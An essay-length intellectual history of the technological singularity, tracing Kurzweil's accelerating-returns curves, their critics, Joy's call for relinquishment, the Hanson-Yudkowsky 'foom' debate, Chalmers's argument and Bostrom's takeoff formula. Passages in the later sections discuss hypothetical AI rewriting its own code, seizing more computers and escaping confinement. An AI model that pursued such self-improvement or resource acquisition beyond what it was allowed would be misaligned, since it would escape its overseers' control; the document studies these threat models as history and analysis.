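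Later researchers kept this approach and set a numerical threshold. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, and asks how likely it is by 2100. Hanson's economy of machine workers, growing at 45% a year, would exceed that threshold. At 30% a year, the world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, slower than the two-year doubling that Hanson had thought might not be fast enough for Vinge.

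## Ray Kurzweil, public controversy and the split in the idea, 1999 to 2007

Ray Kurzweil was writing for the general public while Robin Hanson was working out growth models for his fellow Extropians. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that machines would match and then surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and that people would merge with them. He expanded the argument in a web essay in 2001 and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which came out around the time of a *New Scientist* cover story about him. He based his case on a pattern he called the law of accelerating returns, which he illustrated with many rising curves.

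### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) begins with the idea that each stage of evolution produces better methods, which the next stage uses to move faster. He applies this to both living things and technology. DNA gave life a way to record what had worked, and engineers use computers to design the next generation of computers. Any one method, which he calls a paradigm, produces exponential growth only until it reaches its limits. Then people switch to another, so a series of S-shaped curves adds up to continued exponential growth.

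Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on each machine, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

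He used a scale on which ordinary exponential growth appears as a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil called this "double exponential" growth, meaning that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. For the year *y*, he fitted the formula

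calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives these values:

| Year | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil explained the second exponential by spending. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *N* the amount people spend on computing, and *c* a constant. He assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, and that new knowledge is proportional to all the computing that people do. Then

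dW/dt = c·N·W

If spending stays the same, *W* grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of *W* does too. (Kurzweil's general formula has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, but the formula he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.) The acceleration therefore lasts only as long as spending keeps growing exponentially. It also depends on each unit of computing adding as much knowledge as the last, which Hanson had doubted.

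The second exponential has not continued. For 2026 the formula gives about 10¹⁷ calculations a second for $1,000. A good graphics card performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary operations a second, and perhaps ten times as many of the simplest kind, so the forecast was too high by a factor of a hundred or more. Even on the higher count, computing power per dollar has doubled only about every 17 months since 2000. It has still grown exponentially, but the doubling time has lengthened instead of shortening as forecast.

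Kurzweil also applied the law to technological progress in general, which is much harder to measure. He wrote that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they might need a century of progress, but said that this would take only 25 calendar years. The 25 years have passed, and nobody has built the machines. Nobody knows how to measure a year of progress, so if Kurzweil replied that the machines needed more than a century of it, nobody could check.

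### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the same figure he had used in 1992. In the 2001 essay he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he gave the date as "around 2020". He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion brains in about 2049. In the 2005 book he lowered his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ and again expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by around 2020.

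Kurzweil knew that hardware alone wouldn't produce human-level machines. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, using scanners whose resolution was also improving exponentially. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001) called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. By 2005 he expected an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers able to pass the Turing test by 2029. His date for human-level machines had hardly changed since his 1995 talk, but it was much more precise than the fifty-year range in his 1990 book.

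Kurzweil chose the date of 2045 on a different basis. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, as much as all human brains together. If the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would be a billion times as powerful as humanity. He considered that change profound enough to call the singularity. His projected curve has no break in 2045, so the date depends on the threshold he chose. A billionfold advantage takes about thirty doublings, and a threshold of a thousandfold would have put the date twenty doublings earlier.

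Kurzweil acknowledged that his curve contained no mathematical singularity. Growth would remain finite, and he used "singularity" for its "nearly vertical phase", which would look like a break only to people with the limited minds of the present. He also disagreed with Vinge about what people could foresee. When he finished his first book in the 1980s, he had found it difficult to see past the arrival of smarter machines. Twenty years later, he believed that people could say a good deal about what would follow, mainly because the new intelligence would grow out of human civilisation.

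Kurzweil did argue that human intelligence was a threshold. He wrote that a computer that reached it would "necessarily soar past it", because it would combine human abilities with a machine's speed and memory, and could copy what it learned to other machines. For example, his company had spent years training one computer to recognise speech, and customers could now download the result in seconds. These advantages are real, but he didn't adjust his curve for them, so it passes through the level of the human brain in the 2020s without a bend.

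Kurzweil kept both dates in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). By then, language models had become capable by a route he had mentioned in 2001 but not favoured. He had suggested that neural networks could learn to read in the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Brain scanning, which he called "the most compelling scenario", contributed much less to these models.

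### Whether the milestones make the curve

In 2000 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, spoke right after Kurzweil at an event in Atlanta. Kurzweil's slides began with the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major groups of animals appeared, and ended with modern technology. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves he wants to find". He wrote that an opponent of space travel could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failed Mars missions, and predict that exploration would wind down. He added that in the 1960s anyone could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women and the civil rights movement on a curve that reached its singularity in about 1969.

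Kurzweil replied that adding more machines to his graphs only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculator from 1901 offered better value than a computer from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because speed per dollar is a definite quantity and a critic can look for machines that Kurzweil left out. But Lanier had also objected to the graphing of the history of life, where whoever draws the graph decides what counts as an event.

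People know more about the recent past and divide it more finely, so their lists of major events tend to show history accelerating towards the present, even if they have no theory to defend. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so history seems to approach a singularity at about the present. A historian writing in 1900 could have made the same kind of list and found the singularity at about 1900.

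For the 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists of major events drawn up by other people and found the same acceleration in them. This showed that the pattern didn't depend on his own choice of events, but the people who made the lists also lived in recent times, so they may all have had the same bias toward recent events. In 2005 a reader complained that one of these graphs put the creation of the solar system, the wheel and democracy on a single line.

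Lanier also gave examples of real trends that had stopped, such as the increasing size of dinosaurs. Kurzweil answered that a larger body may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing always helps. When Lanier pointed to the slow progress of transport, Kurzweil said that communication now met many of the needs people had once travelled for, and that it was "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grew exponentially. In January he had written that the law applied to all technology. By July he had narrowed it to information, where the evidence was much better, but the narrower law could support his forecasts about nanomachines only if building them was mainly a problem of information.

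### Limits, software and the economy

Kurzweil answered his critics at length in the ninth chapter of the 2005 book, and Alan reprints part of the chapter in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. One common objection was that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil agreed that limits exist but thought they were very far away. He calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations a second, 10¹⁶ times as many as all human brains. Such a distant limit rules out one reason for an early halt. But aircraft stopped getting faster long before they came near the speed of light, so a distant limit doesn't show that engineers will keep approaching it at the same speed.

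He also argued that a trend can be predictable even when the individual events behind it are not. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas even though they can't follow any one molecule. Similarly, he thought, nobody could say which company would succeed, but the overall price of computing would keep to its curve. But the curve lacks the well-tested physics behind the gas laws and rests on about a century of data.

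His best example was the human genome. In a passage quoted in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, he recalls that in 1990 biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the genome in 15 years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. The job would have taken 10,000 years at a constant speed, but takes between 13 and 14 years if the speed doubles every year. The neuroscientist David Linden later objected that this was progress in collecting data, and that biologists' understanding of what the genome does had grown much more slowly. If Linden is right, better scanners would produce a detailed picture of the brain long before anyone could explain how it works.

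Lanier (2000) made a similar point about software in *One Half a Manifesto*, accusing his colleagues of making a fetish of Moore's law. Ten years earlier, a program had taken an hour to index the files on his laptop. His new laptop was far faster but took all night, because it held much more data and the amount of work had grown faster than the laptop's speed. He predicted that if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, the result would be "a planet of helpdesks", where nearly everyone worked at maintaining computers. Kurzweil replied that speech-recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary had cost $5,000 in 1985, and that software with a 100,000-word vocabulary now cost $50. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, compared with every year for hardware. This estimate supports his claim that software was improving, but it also means that hardware,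 which his graphs tracked, was improving much faster.

The economist John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, thought Kurzweil's book contained a great deal of nonsense but took its use of Moore's law seriously. He argued that even if Moore's law continued, the outcome would depend on how people respond when computing gets cheaper. If the price halves and they buy more than twice as much, computing becomes a growing share of the economy, which eventually grows at something like the speed of Moore's law. If they buy less than twice as much, computing becomes almost free and its contribution to growth fades. Steady growth of about 3% a year would continue only if the response stayed very close to the dividing line, and he thought it had so far been slightly above it. Like Hanson's argument about machine workers, his described an economic threshold that didn't require superhuman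 minds.

Only two of the first 27 comments under his post mention machines that improve themselves. Many of the others discuss whether chips would keep getting faster and how much of their speed bad software would waste. The comments come from a single blog, but they suggest how easily a debate about Kurzweil's book became a debate about Moore's law.

### Bill Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle, who said that robots could never be conscious. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes how Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published. Joy thought the book understated the dangers. He was most troubled by a passage about people who gradually let machines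 make all their decisions until they depended on them too much to turn them off. He learned on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's.

Joy had thought that Moore's law would hold only until about 2010. Progress in electronics made from single molecules persuaded him that it could last another thirty years, so machines in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is about twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. He considered this enough to build what Kurzweil and Moravec imagined, and wrote that once an intelligent robot existed, "it is only a small step to a robot species". He accepted the trend and took the step past the threshold for granted. Yet he admitted that he had never felt, while designing software and processors, that he was making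 an intelligent machine.

Bill Joy worried most that robots, engineered germs and nanomachines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. He thought defensive shields were as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

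Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the international convention of 1972. It shows that a powerful country can abandon a technology that others could easily copy. It is a less encouraging precedent for enforcement, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly continued a very large programme. Joy also recognised that, because companies had strong commercial reasons to develop the new technologies, inspectors would have to examine private businesses and override some of their secrecy. He hoped that scientists would adopt a code of ethics and report violations.

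In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the developments were inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The two men agreed about most of the facts. They often appeared together as the pessimist and the optimist, and Kurzweil wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. According to Joy, Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through", which many people would consider a reason to stop. They disagreed about whether stopping was possible and what harm it would do. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil asked whether anyone was prepared to tell millions of cancer patients that research on new treatments would end because somebody might misuse it.

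Others objected to how Joy imagined the change. The engineer Danny Hillis, whom Joy visited for advice, didn't dispute that people might merge with robots, but told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, accused Joy of tunnel vision because he focused on the machines and ignored how societies respond to them. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely by 2020, but it has not happened. His worry about small groups with engineered germs did not depend on assemblers or robots, and many governments now share it.

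### A religion in technical dress

Several people in the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept had noticed how much the singularity resembled a religious hope. The novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition of dreams of transcendence, which people in the previous century had attached to Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Max More saw in it "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and thought that such an attractive idea needed especially careful examination. Anders Sandberg, worried about its effect on discussion, wrote that people who said nobody could predict anything after the singularity were ending the inquiry, as believers do when they appeal to the will of God.

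All three took the idea seriously. Brin even wrote that he believed in a coming singularity because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". This is a reason to want a singularity or to work for one, but not evidence that one will come.

Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". He therefore distrusted his own reaction to Yudkowsky, who had argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge wanted to agree, but he noticed that this combination of claims had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true. He added that sometimes both claims are true, and recommended watching what happened and comparing it with the different futures people had imagined.

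Lanier was harsher. In the *Manifesto* he listed six beliefs of people he called "cybernetic totalists". The last was that a moment would come, perhaps as early as 2020, when computers would fundamentally change life on Earth. He called this an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and compared it to Marxism because it treated history as predestined. He thought the faith was already doing harm, because people who expected computers to become intelligent put up with bad software. Sandberg told the Extropians in October 2000 that he partly agreed. He wrote that there was a lot of badly thought-out "fluff" about the technological end of history, and that he was responsible for some of it.

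The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the comparison in detail, in work that began to appear shortly after 2007 and led to his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect a new one, where they will live in perfected bodies. Kurzweil himself used religious language. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes evolution as moving towards greater intelligence, beauty and love. He reasons that because people have described God as having these qualities without limit, evolution moves in "a spiritual direction". He also says that no particular story of the twenty-first century is inevitable, which doesn't fit well with Lanier's charge of predestination.

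The resemblance doesn't show that the forecasts are false. People told myths about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and whether a machine can improve its own design doesn't depend on what its builders hope for. But Vinge's warning does give a reason to discount the popularity of a belief, and the confidence of the people who hold it, if the belief would spread because it is comforting or exciting. The criticism is most useful against claims with little other support, such as a precise date for a change that nobody has defined, or a promise that the change will solve every problem.

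### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people used "singularity" for so many ideas that supporters and critics often argued about different things. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the serious ideas into three schools. He gave each a core claim and a strong claim, which is bolder and easier to refute.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and perhaps the writer Alvin Toffler |
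| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than humans can design still smarter ones | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far beyond the human level | Good and Yudkowsky |

The core claims fit together well. Technology could accelerate until it produced minds smarter than humans, which could then improve themselves and make the world very strange. But the strong versions of these claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose machines match humans in 2029 and we want to predict what the world will be like in 2040. A strong believer in accelerating change would extrapolate the curve of past progress. The strong version of the event horizon implies that no prediction deserves any confidence.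 If the strong version of the intelligence explosion is true, the curve will be far too low by 2040, because machines will have been doing the research at the speed of transistors for years. The intelligence explosion also conflicts with the event horizon, since a surge to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens after the horizon.

Yudkowsky's own example was a forecast for 2099 made by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Kurzweil had made forecasts of this kind. He imagined scientists a million times as intelligent as today's, who would think a million times as fast and make a century of progress in an hour. Yet on his own curve, computing power still takes about eight months to double in 2049. If his scientists were at work by then, each doubling would take them more than 600,000 years of thought. That is possible if the problems become enormously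 harder, but he gave no reason to expect that they would.

The division is somewhat unfair to Vinge. His 1993 essay included both the intelligence explosion and the event horizon, and by 1998 he found a milder claim about what people could foresee increasingly plausible, though he still leaned towards the strong one. But Yudkowsky was right that each school needs different evidence. Past prices can support a claim about smooth curves. The strong claim about an explosion depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible, a ratio Yudkowsky had already made central in 1998, and a graph of computing power doesn't show whether that ratio is above or below one.

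Yudkowsky also insisted that a school of thought needs premises and conclusions. The old Extropian FAQ had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, but he saw no reason why such a time would matter. A fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", annoyed him most, and he blamed it on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. These readers learned only that some nerds expected something huge to happen, and they dismissed the idea as "geek religion". Lanier and More had read far more than that, and their criticisms still applied to people in all three schools.

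On an undated page of his website, Yudkowsky wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law". He wanted to know what would happen when technology produced minds above the human level, which nothing on Earth had exceeded for tens of thousands of years. Faster chips might bring the first seed AI sooner, but they would not determine how far it could improve itself or which goals it would keep. He thought the word "singularity" had acquired too many "unsavory connotations" since he helped found his institute, and he told readers to forget it. He also declared obsolete everything he had written in 2002 or earlier, including "Staring Into the Singularity" and its halving argument.

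## How the idea reached AI safety research, and how far the influence can be traced

Yudkowsky stopped using the word "singularity" but kept the claim that a machine able to improve itself would mark a break from everything before it. Over the next nine years the claim moved, under several names, from a blog debate to a philosophy journal, a book by Nick Bostrom and a charitable foundation.

### The 2008 debate

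Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky shared the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where they argued about self-improving AI in June 2008 and again from November. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of readers followed the debate.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that planned to improve the tools it used to improve its tools, and to keep the results secret until it could take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s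 and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few key ideas.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point, because a computer mouse doesn't change the engineer's brain. He distinguished a design process from the things it designs. Evolution kept producing new animals while mutation and selection stayed nearly the same, and scientific knowledge has accumulated while human brains stayed the same. An AI that rewrote its own code would be changing the design process itself. He compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He expected an AI's progress to be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

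Yudkowsky now used the threshold claim against forecasts that extrapolated past trends. Hanson had estimated from past growth that the next great innovation might make the economy double every month or so. Yudkowsky objected that a drug adding five IQ points and a superintelligence could not both have that effect, and called the estimate "sheer Kurzweilian thinking". Hanson replied that he had averaged over his uncertainty about what the innovation would be and had never said that the kind of innovation made no difference.

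Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's distinction against history. If improvements to the designing process matter most, writing and scientific method should have caused the great accelerations in growth. But few early farmers could write, and scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky answered that growth is a poor measure of design. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better but need 10% more food, so the same rabbits would support fewer wolves. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves him without most of the evidence that could have supported him. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the designing process to speed up growth if past changes hadn't.

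In December Hanson summed up the claim as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. He thought his argument would hold even if the rapid phase took two years. He also thought there was plenty of room for improvement above human level, because scientists spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas. Hanson said that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

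They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, which a small team could find through a few deep insights, while Hanson expected it to need a great deal of accumulated content. By 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had scaled up and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in the debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review, scores only the predictions that now have strong evidence for or against them, so it leaves out those about what a machine would do once it had passed the threshold.

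### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper after an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers then set out three premises:

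1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops people or machines from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. They can improve a program or a learning algorithm, but a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, so emulation alone would not lead to AI+.

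The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations, but if the gains halve each time, intelligence never improves that much. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He doubted that returns would diminish because a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person had allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. One example is weak support, and Turing also had the mathematics of his time to build on.

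He also showed that the argument does not require general intelligence. It requires an ability, plausibly programming, that helps a system create successors with more of that ability. The ability must also correlate with others that people care about, such as doing science. If he is right, a machine could pass the threshold while still worse than people at many things, and a test of all-round human ability would miss it. He admitted that the answer also depends on how intelligence is measured, since a steady proportional gain on one scale may be a shrinking one on another.

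Chalmers kept I. J. Good's mechanism and the word "singularity", but he rejected the hardware forecasts because he thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years (by 2040), but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper, and he replied in 2012. Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem was that humanity might die out long before anyone built a superintelligent machine. Chalmers calls such an obstacle a defeater. His argument is conditional on there being no defeaters, so Prinz's objection does not refute it. In an account of a talk by Chalmers that appeared at IEET, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, but only by comparison, on a scale that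 nobody knows how to apply to machines.

Chalmers thought that if a singularity did not happen, the most likely reason would be that those able to create it chose not to or were stopped by others. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI more intelligent than humans, because a foreign power would then build it first. Vinge had made the same argument about competition in 1993.

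### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn his side of the debate into a research problem. He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies down if it is below one. Fermi let *k* reach 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold before he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without the delay, the same *k* would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

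Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. He could do so because he understood uranium atoms, and the graph of past neutron counts would not have told him. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands minds that well. He hoped only to find out which of three cases was most likely when AIs put their intelligence into becoming more intelligent:

- With *k* below one, progress fizzles out. Suppose that results grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. A thousand units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement, adding those to the work raises the yield to 6.915, and after that almost nothing changes.
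- With *k* slightly above one, AIs gradually do more of the world's work and economic growth speeds up over years. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- With *k* far above one, the first AI to reach this state rewrites its software or acquires more computers, and becomes enormously more capable before anybody could build a new chip factory.

He favoured the third, mainly because of human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become exponentially harder to find. This evidence covers only brains up to the human level, and Yudkowsky listed as an open question whether a self-improving machine might have used up the easy gains by the time it reached that level.

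This *k* is the ratio from his 1998 reply to Max More, but he had since abandoned nearly all the ideas that accompanied it. He distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup, "now often termed a 'Singularity'", and declined to forecast a date, telling other forecasters, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

### The institute's new name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a training organisation co-founded by its chancellor, Ray Kurzweil, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit and the Singularity Institute's brand (Singularity University, 2012). Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, said that "singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000. Singularity University planned to add sessions on energy, medicine and entrepreneurship. The sale therefore left the word with people who used it for accelerating technology in general,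 so those who meant self-improving AI had to find another term.

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its announcement, MIRI (2013) said it changed the name to avoid confusion with another organisation. Its market research had also found that academics could feel awkward working for an organisation with a narrow or "partisan" name. The mission stayed the same. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser had already declared outreach "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". One reader, commenting on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, was glad to see the word "singularity" dropped because it had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions.

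### *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether people could build a "seed" AI in a way that let them survive the intelligence explosion that followed. "Seed AI" was Yudkowsky's term from the 1990s. Bostrom wrote in the preface that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near or on anyone being able to predict its date. He thought a breakthrough was somewhat likely within the century, and spent most of the book on what would happen afterwards.

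He described the speed of the takeoff with a short formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply the effort. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to supply most of it. The consequences depend on how recalcitrance changes with the system's intelligence *I*:

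| Source of the effort | Recalcitrance | Growth of *I* |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed team of people | constant | straight line |
| The system, in proportion to *I* | constant | exponential |
| The system, in proportion to *I* | rises in proportion to *I* | straight line |
| The system, in proportion to *I* | falls as 1/*I* | infinite at a finite date |

The last row shows growth at rate kx², the law von Foerster's team had used to date doomsday. The third row shows that crossing over is not enough to produce this growth. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall and judged a fast or medium takeoff likely, but could not exclude a slow one. The summary's author doubted that the argument works. The formula makes the disagreement clear but can't resolve it, because nobody has a unit for any of its three quantities.

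Bostrom kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, the difficulty of confining a superior mind, and his own 1998 view that a superintelligence could have any goal. He left out the Extropians' optimism. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he compares people facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb.

### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wanted a term for funding decisions that would cover more than superintelligence. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as Cotra later would, by comparing its effects with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version. AI would count if it could do any of three things:

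- carry out all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then causes such a transition
- do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people
- drive such a transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons

Such a system does not have to be conscious, match people at everything or improve itself. A program that only read scientific papers and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up discovery enough. Open Philanthropy later stressed that it meant a much larger change than what people usually call a "fourth industrial revolution".

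Hanson had used Karnofsky's comparison with farming and industry in 1998 to describe the economic version of the singularity, and the definition still sets a threshold. The first version defines that threshold as a historical change, which people can recognise only once it is under way. The test based on wages is easier to apply in advance, though somebody would still have to show that machines could do the work at that price.

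He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He gave little weight to the old calculations of when computers would match the brain, which suggested that computers might already have done so. He relied more on recent progress in deep learning and on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

### What the words show

The change of vocabulary is well documented. Yudkowsky's June 2008 post is titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" in the 2013 book of the debate, but the link to the original still contains "singularity". Later, a researcher at the University of Nottingham traced "superintelligence" through several databases. In Google's collection of books, the word is rare until about 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, and then its use rises sharply. In news coverage, its use first increases around 2014 and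 then rises almost vertically around 2022.

The first increase is good evidence that Bostrom influenced use of the word "superintelligence". The second is much larger and roughly coincides with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT and similar products probably did more than Bostrom's book to spread the word. Counts of words or searches can also mislead. For example, the highest peak on Google Trends came in 2020, with the release of the comedy film *Superintelligence*.

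Critics and admirers agree that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* led people to take the idea more seriously. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) credits Kurzweil with popularising the idea and Bostrom with making it legitimate. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, complained in *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) that people quoted a philosopher "as gospel" on machine learning. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) says that the book did more than any other to move concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious", but attributes legislators' interest mainly to what OpenAI had released.

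### People, money and meetings

AI safety research has closer personal links to the singularity advocates than its vocabulary suggests. Bostrom, who had argued on the Extropians' list in the 1990s, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Anders Sandberg worked there, and Hanson was a research associate. MIRI (2013) names the four participants in its first research workshop, in November 2012: Yudkowsky, two Google employees and Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley. Christiano was the first author of a 2017 paper on training AI from people's comparisons between pairs of its attempts. His co-authors included Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT.

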